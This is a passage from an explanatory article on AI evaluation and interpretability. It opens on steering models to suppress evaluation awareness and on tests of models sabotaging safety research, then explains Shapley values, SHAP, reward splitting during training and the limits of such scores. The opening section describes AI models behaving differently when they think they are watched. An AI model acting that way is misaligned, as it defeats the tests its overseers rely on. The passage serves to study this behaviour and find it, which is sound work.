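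The controls should also come from similar pairs of prompts, have the same length in each layer, and cause a similar loss of ability. A comment on *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* predicts controls matched for loss of ability, on the grounds that misbehaviour may require intelligence. A damaged model might fail to complete a harmful plan that an undamaged one would, so poor matching can hide misbehaviour as well as create it.

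Developers should then vary the steering strength. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers chose strengths informally, to produce the largest visible effects without garbling the text. If awareness is what restrains a model, bad behaviour should rise as awareness falls and level off once awareness is gone. If the rate kept climbing after that, it would indicate that steering is changing something else. Adding the vector should reduce bad behaviour, unless it is already at zero.

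Researchers have also tested steering on models with known behaviour. Hua and colleagues trained a model on documents stating that it uses type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, during evaluations but not in deployment. Because they knew how the model should behave in deployment, they could check whether steering made it act as if deployed, and it did. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that outputs a marker when it believes it is in an evaluation. In this model, steering vectors worked less well than prompts. A system prompt stating that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker on every dataset. However, a habit that researchers have trained into a model may be easier to switch off than one that arose naturally.

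Steering results are most usefully compared with results from realistic scenarios that need no steering. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. UK AISI reports that models could not reliably distinguish ordinary deployment tasks run in its improved test environment from real deployment data. When asked, however, the models could still reliably identify the alignment tests from the tasks themselves.

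Making the task more believable may therefore matter more than making the surroundings more realistic. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found that evaluation awareness in open-weight models depended on how plausible the task was. Continuing real transcripts, as in the experiment on destructive actions, keeps the task believable when testing behaviour that has already occurred in real use. This method doesn't work for the rare, high-stakes situations that developers most want to test, because no transcripts of them exist yet.

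## How Shapley values divide an output among its parts

Steering experiments estimate the effect of one cause by changing it alone. When an output has several causes, the effect of each can depend on which others are present, so testing each one separately may not explain the whole output. Shapley values divide the output among its causes by averaging each cause's effect over the possible combinations of the others.

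The calculation starts from a value function v(S), which gives the system's output when only the parts in the set S are present. The parts might be words in a prompt, layers of a network or sentences in an answer. A part's marginal contribution is the change in v when it joins the parts already there. Its Shapley value is the average of this change over every order in which the n parts could be added:

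φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before part i. Lloyd Shapley developed the formula for games in which players cooperate. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he described the result as a player's expected marginal worth to "a coalition formed at random".

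In the earlier draft-answer example, either addition alone raised the score from 10 to 12, but both together lowered it to 7. Whichever addition comes first contributes 2 points and the second contributes −5, so each has a Shapley value of −1.5, the average of the two.

### The axioms and the role of additivity

Modern accounts usually derive the formula from four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the output with all parts minus the output with none.
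- Symmetry: two parts that always make the same difference receive equal shares.
- Null player: a part that never makes a difference receives zero.
- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, each part's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

Shapley's 1953 paper, *A value for n-person games*, used only three axioms because its efficiency axiom already assigned null players a value of zero, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* shows.

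Additivity makes the solution unique. Consider a simple value function that equals c when every member of some group is present and 0 otherwise. The other three axioms leave only one way to divide c: outsiders get nothing, and the members split it equally. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, use the fact that every value function is a sum of such simple ones, plus a constant. For a single part, c is its effect when added alone. For a pair, c is the interaction, and larger groups have similar terms. Additivity then requires the shares to add up across all these simple functions:

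φᵢ = effect of i alone + 1/2 of each pair interaction + 1/3 of each three-way interaction + …

where the sums include only groups that contain i. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, recommend this version as the more intuitive definition. In the draft-answer example, it gives 2 + (−7)/2 = −1.5.

The Shapley formula can divide a system's output even when the system isn't additive, as it does with the draft's score. The additivity axiom concerns adding two value functions, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. If a reward is their sum, a sentence's share of the reward is its share of the helpfulness score plus its share of the safety score. The axiom gives no such rule for a reward that is the lower of the two scores.

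### "And" and "or"

Shapley values split interactions equally among the parts involved, so very different systems can receive the same scores. Suppose an output is 0 when two parts are both absent and 1 when both are present. Each part scores 1/2 whether the output requires both parts (an "and" system) or either one is enough (an "or" system).

| System | One part present | Both present | Shapley value of each part | Interaction | Loss from removing one part |
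|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 | 1 |
| "Or" | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Additive | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the "and" system, the part added first contributes 0 and the part added second contributes 1. In the "or" system, the order is reversed. Each part comes first in half of the orders, so its average contribution is 0.5 in both systems. But removing one part reduces the output from 1 to 0 in the "and" system and leaves it at 1 in the "or" system. Only the additive system gives each part a score equal to the output lost when that part is removed.

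### SHAP as the best additive fit

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied Shapley values to individual predictions under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). They treat an explanation as a simpler model of the original one:

g(S) = φ₀ + the sum of φᵢ over the parts in S

The Shapley values are the numbers that minimise the weighted squared error between v(S) and g(S) over all sets, when a set of s parts has the weight

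(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ]

Here C(n, s) is the number of sets of size s. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fit must be exact for those two sets. With ten parts, a set of one or nine has 70 times the weight of a set of five.

Lundberg and Lee also derive the Shapley formula without the additivity axiom. They instead require the scores to add up to the prediction, missing parts to score zero, and a part's score not to fall if the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much in every context.

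People assume additivity again when they read the scores as an explanation. With one part present, g predicts an output of 0.5 in both the "and" and the "or" system, but the true output is 0 for "and" and 1 for "or". No additive explanation can fit better if it must match the outputs with no parts and with both.

*Beyond Additivity* (She, 2025) argues that the Shapley framework implicitly assumes an additive value function. This is true under the paper's statistical reading, which treats each v(S) as the sum of the parts' true values plus random error. But the Shapley axioms do not require the value function to be additive, and the formula gives an answer for any value function. However, adding the scores of the parts in a partial set may not predict that set's output.

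She proposes fixing this by learning an increasing transformation of the output that makes it as close to additive as possible. This could work when effects add on a different scale, such as in log-odds but not in probabilities. But no increasing transformation can make the "and" system additive. Each part alone has the same value as no parts, so any additive rule would give the pair that value too.

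### What "absent" means

Few models can run with part of their input missing, so researchers have to decide what replaces an absent part. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe three common choices:

- A single reference replaces the part with a fixed value, such as zero or a blank.
- The marginal version averages the output over typical values of the absent parts, ignoring the values of those present.
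- The conditional version averages only over values that occur together with the parts present.

The last two agree in general only when the parts are statistically independent. Suppose a model outputs its first input and ignores the second, but in the data the two are always equal, either both 1 or both −1. For an input of (1, 1), the choice changes the scores:

| Version | Neither input | First only | Second only | Both | Shapley values |
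|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Conditional | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The marginal version correctly identifies the input that the model uses, but it runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as (1, −1). The conditional version avoids these combinations but treats the model as an "or" of the two inputs, because knowing either one is enough to predict the output. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional version, then suggest assuming that the inputs are independent to make it easier to compute, which gives the marginal version.

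Enouen and Liu, who use the conditional version, propose training a purely additive model on the same data and trusting SHAP if that model is as accurate as the original. A large gap in accuracy, such as the one they found in classifying pictures of birds, is a good reason to distrust SHAP. Equal accuracy is weaker evidence for trusting it when inputs are correlated. The model in the table is already additive, so it would pass this check with no gap in accuracy, yet the conditional version gives it an interaction of −1.

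### Separate scores for interactions

One way to tell "and" from "or" is to score pairs of parts as well as single parts. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) scores each single part by its effect when added alone. It scores each pair by averaging the pair's interaction over random orders of the parts, measured each time in the presence of everything that comes before both. The "and" system then scores 0 for each part and 1 for the pair, while the "or" system scores 1 for each part and −1 for the pair. In a model that judges a text's sentiment, "not" and "good" should interact this way, and Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest that a network without such an interaction needs fixing.

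The four axioms no longer determine a unique answer once groups have scores. The older Shapley interaction index keeps the ordinary Shapley values for single parts and adds scores for pairs. In the "and" system, it gives 0.5 to each part and 1 to the pair, which add up to twice the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues restore the correct total and add a fifth axiom, which lets a group's effect enter the scores of smaller groups only if those groups are of the largest size allowed a score.

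Tsai and colleagues object that this favours the largest groups. Their faithful Shapley index extends the least-squares fit behind SHAP, choosing the scores for parts and pairs that best predict v(S). The two methods already differ when an output of 1 requires three parts and the explanation stops at pairs:

| Method | Score of each part | Score of each pair | Prediction with one part | Prediction with two parts |
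|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Faithful Shapley | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1/6 |

The true output with one or two parts is 0. The faithful index has half the weighted squared error of Shapley-Taylor, but it gives every part a negative score, even though adding a part never lowers the output. The faithful index is better for predicting the output of partial sets, while Shapley-Taylor scores are easier to interpret individually.

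Both methods become slow as the number of parts grows. With 20 parts there are only 210 scores for parts and pairs, but an exact calculation needs the output for all 1,048,576 sets. At a hundredth of a second each, that takes about three hours, and with 30 parts it takes about four months. *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) speeds up the step that turns these outputs into faithful scores by up to 280 times, and completes it for 20 parts in under ten seconds. It still needs every output, so each additional part doubles the number of model runs. Researchers who can accept approximate scores sample some of the sets or orders instead.

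### SCAR: sharing a reward among segments

Shapley values can also supply rewards during training. A reward model usually scores only the complete response, so the language model has little information about which words earned the score. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, divide the score among segments of the response:

1. Split the response into tokens, phrases or sentences.
2. Let v(S) be the reward model's score when blank spaces replace the segments outside S, and set v to 0 for the empty set.
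3. Calculate each segment's share.
4. Pay that share when the segment ends, in place of most or all of the final reward.

Owen values, a variant of Shapley values, reduce computation by arranging segments in nested groups and treating other groups as entirely present or entirely absent. The number of scores needed then grows with the square of the number of segments. Using phrases instead of tokens also reduced computation. On summaries, 1,000 training steps took 7 GPU hours with phrases and 48 with tokens.

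Cao and colleagues trained models with up to seven billion parameters on three tasks. The average rewards on test prompts were:

| Task | Reward at the end | Reward spread evenly over tokens | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

In comparisons judged by language models, SCAR's summaries beat those of ordinary RLHF 61.2% of the time, and its answers to instructions won 56.3% of the time. SCAR also beat a method that divides the reward according to the reward model's attention, winning 60.3% of the time on summaries and 54.9% on instructions. Spreading the reward evenly helped much less, so most of the gain comes from how SCAR divides the reward, not just from giving it earlier.

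The sign of a segment's Shapley value is not meaningful, however, because Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point. Adding 5 to every score, with v still 0 for the empty set, would add 1 to the Shapley value of each segment in a five-segment response. A segment with a value of −0.5 would then have a value of 0.5 and appear to help.

*ShapE-GRPO* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) objects that Shapley values suit parts whose order doesn't matter, whereas swapping two sentences can change a text's meaning. This objection is weaker than it looks, because SCAR keeps every segment in its original position and the formula varies only the order in which the blanks are filled in. A more practical difficulty is that the reward model has to score texts full of gaps. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this may not suit automatic checks that only look at a final answer.

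Dependence between segments causes another problem because the language model writes them in order. Cao and colleagues prove that SCAR doesn't change which model is optimal, since the segments' shares always add up to the complete response's original reward. But they train with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that evaluates each choice by the rewards that come after it. A segment's share also depends on later text, so a later choice can change an earlier segment's share, and PPO doesn't count that change when evaluating the later choice.

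Suppose a response earns 1 point if it answers the question at least once, and the first sentence has already done so:

| Next step | Share of first sentence | Payment after the choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Repeat the answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The totals are equal, but PPO would favour repetition. In the "and" case, where a claim is worth 1 point only with its evidence, adding the evidence raises the total by 1 but brings a later reward of only 0.5. Developers could avoid both errors by rewarding each segment for the change in score it causes when added to the text so far. The repeated answer would then receive 0, and the evidence would receive 1. This method uses only the order in which the model wrote the segments, whereas Shapley values average over all orders. SCAR's results suggest that the distortion was not severe on these tasks. In two of them, a fifth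 of the reward still came at the end, which would have reduced the distortion.

### ShapE-GRPO: sharing a reward among candidate answers

Ai and colleagues apply the idea to a model that offers several candidate answers in one response and lets the user pick one. The reward for the response is the score of its best candidate. Ordinary GRPO gives that reward to every token, so tokens in poor candidates get the same reward as those in the best one.

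ShapE-GRPO gives each candidate its Shapley value multiplied by the number of candidates, K, and keeps the full reward for any accompanying reasoning. The calculation takes little compute because the value of a set is its highest score. If three candidates score 5, 4 and 3, all three reach 3 points, so they share those points equally. Two reach the fourth point and split it, and the best candidate alone gets the fifth. The Shapley values are 2.5, 1.5 and 1, which add up to 5. Dividing the score into layers this way relies on the additivity axiom.

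When scores are 0 or 1, the game is an "or", so one correct candidate is enough for the full reward. If m of the K candidates are correct, each correct one receives K/m and the others receive nothing. The equal split is an advantage here. If two candidates are correct, removing either one leaves the reward unchanged, so the model would learn nothing from either under a rule that credited each candidate only with the reward lost by removing it.

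Ai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give four candidates per response. They also tested a winner-takes-all rule, which rewards only the best candidate, or splits the reward if candidates tie for best.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Winner takes all | ShapE-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (0 to 1) | 0.654 | 0.658 | 0.642 | 0.672 |
| Code (share solved) | 0.398 | 0.465 | 0.418 | 0.510 |
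| Films, with user history (0 to 5) | 2.872 | 3.710 | 3.550 | 4.141 |
| Films, without user history (0 to 5) | 3.395 | 3.627 | 2.497 | 3.821 |

On films with user history, ShapE-GRPO levelled off after about 160 training steps, compared with 240 for GRPO. On code, the gain was 18 more of the 400 test problems. Ai and colleagues interpret the lead over winner-takes-all as support for the Shapley split. But the code scores are 0 or 1, so both rules divide the reward among the correct candidates in the same proportions, and the gap of nine percentage points must come from something else, such as the multiplication by K or chance differences between training runs.

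The split can also work against variety, which is one of the method's aims. Suppose a travel assistant makes two suggestions. Nine in ten users would enjoy any national park, and the rest would enjoy only a factory tour. The first suggestion is a park. Before GRPO's normalisation, the average rewards for the second suggestion are:

| Second suggestion | Users with a suitable option | Reward under GRPO | Reward under ShapE-GRPO |
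|---|---|---|---|
| Another park | 90% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Factory tour | 100% | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The pair of suggestions is better with the tour than with a second park, but ShapE-GRPO rewards the second park more. The second park receives half the credit for satisfying users whom the first park already satisfied. Ai and colleagues prove that their method leaves the sum of the training signals in a response unchanged if all candidates have the same length, but that does not ensure that training pushes each candidate in the right direction. GRPO's signal is noisier but favours the tour. Rewarding the second suggestion only for what it adds to the first would also favour the tour, because a second park would get no reward.

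## What Shapley scores fail to tell about a model

People who use SHAP scores to explain a prediction often want to know what would happen if the input changed. A rejected loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would help, and an auditor may ask whether a medical model reacts to the watermark on an X-ray. A Shapley score is a poor guide to either question because it averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features, and it compares the input with typical inputs, which may be very different from it.

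### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large family of scoring methods can do no better than guessing at such questions. The family includes SHAP and integrated gradients, a method that adds up the output's slope along a straight path from a reference input to the actual one. Its members have two properties:

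- Complete: the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline, which is one or more reference inputs, such as the training data.
- Linear: if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

"Linear" has a special meaning here. It concerns additively separable models, whose terms may be curved. For such a model, the two properties leave only one possible score:

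score of feature j = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the baseline

This formula contains no information about the slope of fⱼ near the input. Suppose a feature has the value 1, and the baseline is a single reference input where it is 0. The score is then the output at 1 minus the output at 0. Here are three models made of straight segments:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.75 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Score |
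|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.2 | 2 |
| Q | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| R | 5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.2 | −3 |

P and Q have the same score, but a small increase in the feature raises the output of P and lowers that of Q. P and R behave identically near the input, yet their scores have opposite signs.

The general proof works the same way. It takes any behaviour near the input and extends the function outwards in a straight line. Adjusting the slope of that line changes the average over the baseline, and so can produce any score. The baseline must include some values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain these extensions. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

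Suppose a user must say from the scores alone whether the output rises with the feature. If the user answers "rises" with probability t when shown the score of 2, the answer is right with probability t for P and 1 − t for Q. The user's guaranteed accuracies on rising and falling models therefore add up to at most 100%, which a coin flip also achieves.

The proof uses only sums of one-feature functions, which contain no interactions, so checking a model for interactions would not make its scores safe to read this way. The failure comes from curvature combined with a baseline some distance from the input.

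The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not show that the networks developers train resemble Q. It also does not apply if the user knows that the model is linear, because a linear model with weight β gives a feature the score β·(x − baseline average), and dividing the score by (x − baseline average) recovers β. The sign of the score alone can still mislead. If the weight is −2 and the feature is 1 below average, the score is 2, although raising the feature would lower the output.

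Bilodeau and colleagues also show that errors can be common even in very simple models. In one example, f(x) = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the input is 1, and the baseline values have an average of 0 and an average square of 0.75. The Shapley score is 0.25a − 1 and the slope at the input is 2a − 1, so their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time.

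### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether trained networks behave better than the worst case. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and examined 20 test inputs per network. They varied each feature's value by up to 10% of its range and asked whether raising it increased the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it.

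SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. Methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, such as its gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method performed close to random guessing.

The direction test was unnecessarily hard for SHAP because it treated a higher score as evidence that the output rises with the feature. SHAP would fail that test even on a perfectly linear model if the features were below average as often as above. Integrated gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, so that the difference from it couldn't be negative, than when the baseline was zero. Dividing each score by the feature's difference from the baseline might therefore have helped. The flaw in the direction test doesn't explain the poor results on sensitivity, which depended only on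 the size of the scores.

The paper's alternative is to run the model on changed inputs. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, a user can sample random points near the input and report an effect when the output changes. This never gives a false alarm. In the paper's example, the user wants to detect a change of more than 1% in the output when features change by up to 5%. By the paper's formula, five runs would detect such an effect from one feature 92% of the time. For ten features at once, such as ten pixels of a watermark, detecting the effect more than 90% of the time takes about 20,000 runs, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

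### Products of features

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) connects the usefulness of the scores to additivity. For a linear model with independent features, each score is the feature's weight times its difference from its average, which is a sensible measure of the feature's contribution. The additivity axiom helps to ensure this, because without it a method could give zero to features that don't affect the output and split the output equally among the others, whatever their weights.

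Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values are as uninformative for non-additive models as splitting the output equally among the features is for linear ones. Their example is a model that multiplies d independent features, each with mean zero. If any feature is unknown, the expected product is zero. The whole output therefore appears only when the last feature is added, and averaging over all orderings gives each feature f(x)/d.

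For example, the features might be 10, 0.1 and 2, with a product of 2:

| Feature value | Shapley score | Change in output if the feature rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 |

The equal scores don't show that one feature has a hundred times the effect of another, though they are a defensible division of credit, since the expected output is zero if any one feature is missing. If all the features were positive, explaining the logarithm of the output would turn the product into a sum and give each feature its own score. But these features average zero, so they also take negative values, and the logarithm can't be used here.

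### Irrelevant features with high scores

Scores can also rank features in the wrong order, at least by one strict standard. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the output, and a sufficient set is minimal if removing any one feature would make it insufficient. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) calls a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal sufficient set.

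Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give an example with only two features. With one choice of its free parameter, the outputs are:

| | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | −5 | 3 |
| A = 1 | 1 | 1 |

A model with two binary features, A and B, outputs 1 when both are 1. Fixing A at 1 guarantees that output whatever B is, so B is irrelevant. If all four cases are equally likely, the average output is 0 with neither feature known, 1 with A known, 2 with B known, and 1 with both known. A contributes 1 when it comes first and −1 when it comes second, so its Shapley score, the average of the two, is 0. B contributes 2 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so its score is 1. B therefore gets all the credit for the output, even though it is irrelevant and A alone is enough to determine it.

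Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 functions of four yes-or-no features. For 99.67% of them, at least one input gives an irrelevant feature a non-zero Shapley score. For 61.72%, at least one input gives an irrelevant feature a larger score, ignoring signs, than a relevant one. These percentages overstate how often the problem occurs, because a function is counted even if only one of its 16 inputs fails. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in at most about 10% of all function-input pairs.

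These problems were more frequent in some models trained on data. Across six small datasets, the share of inputs with a misranked feature ranged from 3.1% to 59.4%. A follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), proves that functions with these problems exist for any number of features above a small minimum. Létoffé and colleagues extend the result to models with numerical outputs, including smooth ones.

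These results depend on the definition of relevance. One of the four-feature functions outputs 1 for the input (0, 0, 0, 1). It outputs 0 only when the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three differs from this input. Fixing those three at their current values guarantees an output of 1, so the first feature is irrelevant by that definition. It scores −0.172, while the others score 0.120 each. But the output can change only while the first feature is 0, so its negative score reflects a real weakness of the current input that the definition ignores. A's score of 0 in the example with A and B is harder to defend, because changing A alone moves the output from 1 to 3.

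### Additivity or the value function

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) argues that the value function is at fault, not Shapley's formula. SHAP's value function v(S) is the average output when the features in S are known. The paper proposes setting v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S is enough to keep the output close to its current value, and to 0 otherwise. In the example with A and B, A then scores 1 and B scores 0. The paper proves that a feature's new score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

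The repair has drawbacks. The new scores are never negative, so they can't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. In the four-feature example, the first feature's negative score would become 0, and readers would lose the warning it provided. The new scores are also much harder to compute. For certain simple Boolean circuits, efficient algorithms can compute the ordinary scores, but computing the new ones is NP-hard, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist.

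A version that needs less computation replaces the model's output with 1 if it is close to the output being explained and 0 if it isn't, then runs SHAP as usual. On six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total, this reduced the number of misrankings from 43 to none. It doesn't guarantee correct rankings for every model, though. If a model outputs only 0 or 1, and the output being explained is 1, the replacement changes nothing, so the four-feature example would keep its score of −0.172.

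The repair keeps the Shapley formula and all its axioms, including additivity, so additivity can't be causing the misrankings. Additivity also isn't needed to derive the equal shares in the product example. Every incomplete set in that example has the value zero, so the features are interchangeable, and symmetry and efficiency alone require equal shares.

The impossibility theorem depends on completeness as well as additivity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between this output and an average one, so they have to reflect the model's behaviour far from the input, even when the user is asking about small changes. A model's gradient isn't complete, but it is linear in Bilodeau and colleagues' sense, because the slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes. They prove that the gradient can always detect whether the output is sensitive to a feature, if the change is small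 enough.

### A test on sparse autoencoder features

Researchers could also use SHAP to find which internal features of a language model matter for a behaviour. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested this on GPT-2 Small with sparse autoencoder features in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They trained a linear probe to classify film reviews as positive or negative from these features, and averaged each feature's SHAP score over 2,000 reviews. They then increased 116 features one at a time and measured how much GPT-2's log-odds of "wonderful" over "awful" changed. They repeated the test with a small neural network in place of the linear probe.

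| Score | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| SHAP, small neural network | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients, small neural network | 0.28 | −0.05 |

SHAP scores weakly tracked the size of a feature's effect but not its direction. The probe's weights, which need no further calculation, did track direction.

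Averaging probably explains why the scores did not show direction for the linear probe. A feature's average score equals its weight times the difference between its average activation in the 2,000 reviews and in the 100 background reviews used as the baseline. Both samples come from the same collection, so the size and sign of this difference are mostly due to chance. Scores for single sentences support this explanation. Among the features active in a sentence, the correlation with direction was 0.14 for that sentence's own scores and −0.31 for the averaged scores.

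SHAP's advantage on size may partly come from the design of the test. Xie and Al-Moubayed made larger changes to features with larger typical activations. Such features also tend to have larger SHAP scores, but not larger probe weights. Multiplying each probe weight by the feature's typical activation would make the comparison fairer.

The correlations of 0.26, 0.28 and 0.41 stayed significant after correction for the number of tests. With random draws of only 20 features, no single correlation stayed significant after this correction, although the averages over ten draws were similar for the linear probe (0.26 for SHAP on size and 0.32 for the weights on direction). The effects are changes in GPT-2's predictions, while the scores explain the probe, so some of the mismatch may arise because the probe relies on features that GPT-2 does not use in the same way.

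Effects still had to be measured even when the methods agreed. For the neural network, SHAP and two gradient-based methods had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, far higher than their correlations with the measured effects. Their agreement is unsurprising, since all three compare the same activations with the same background sample.

In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a short clause such as "it was wonderful", SHAP told the changed features apart from random other features with an AUROC of 0.79. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.52, close to guessing. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

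### Uses that survive

These objections are weakest when Shapley scores are used to divide credit. When a developer splits a reward among the segments of a response, there is a total to divide, and the axioms are reasonable conditions for a fair split. The developer can also check the result by measuring whether training improves. If a model is known to be additive, the scores are also informative as explanations, because each score equals its feature's own contribution relative to the baseline.

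A developer with thousands of features can still use SHAP to choose which ones to test first. With a correlation of 0.26 between score and effect, a feature in the top half by score would be in the top half by effect about 59% of the time, assuming the two are jointly normally distributed. That is only slightly better than the 50% expected from a random order. Kumar and colleagues also accept that the scores might prompt an investigation, but doubt that they can answer a specific question.

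A feature with a low score should still be tested. Feature A in the two-feature example scores zero because its contributions of 1 and −1 cancel. Bilodeau and colleagues point to an analysis of cancer trials that treated near-zero Shapley values as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Removing the rule and measuring the result is safer.

Audits for bias face two further problems, both described by Kumar and colleagues. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the unrealistic combinations of feature values that a common version of SHAP creates, so the models' scores looked fair. Scores can also change when the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose a protected attribute and an independent feature each contribute 1 point, and the data also contain an exact copy of the protected attribute. Under the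 version of SHAP that accounts for correlations, including the copy in the analysis cuts the protected attribute's score from 1 to 0.5.

Using Shapley scores to decide whether a model is ready for use is riskier still. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP scores represent but still used them to judge whether a model was ready. Another study, by Weerts and colleagues, found no evidence that seeing the scores helped people judge whether a prediction was correct.
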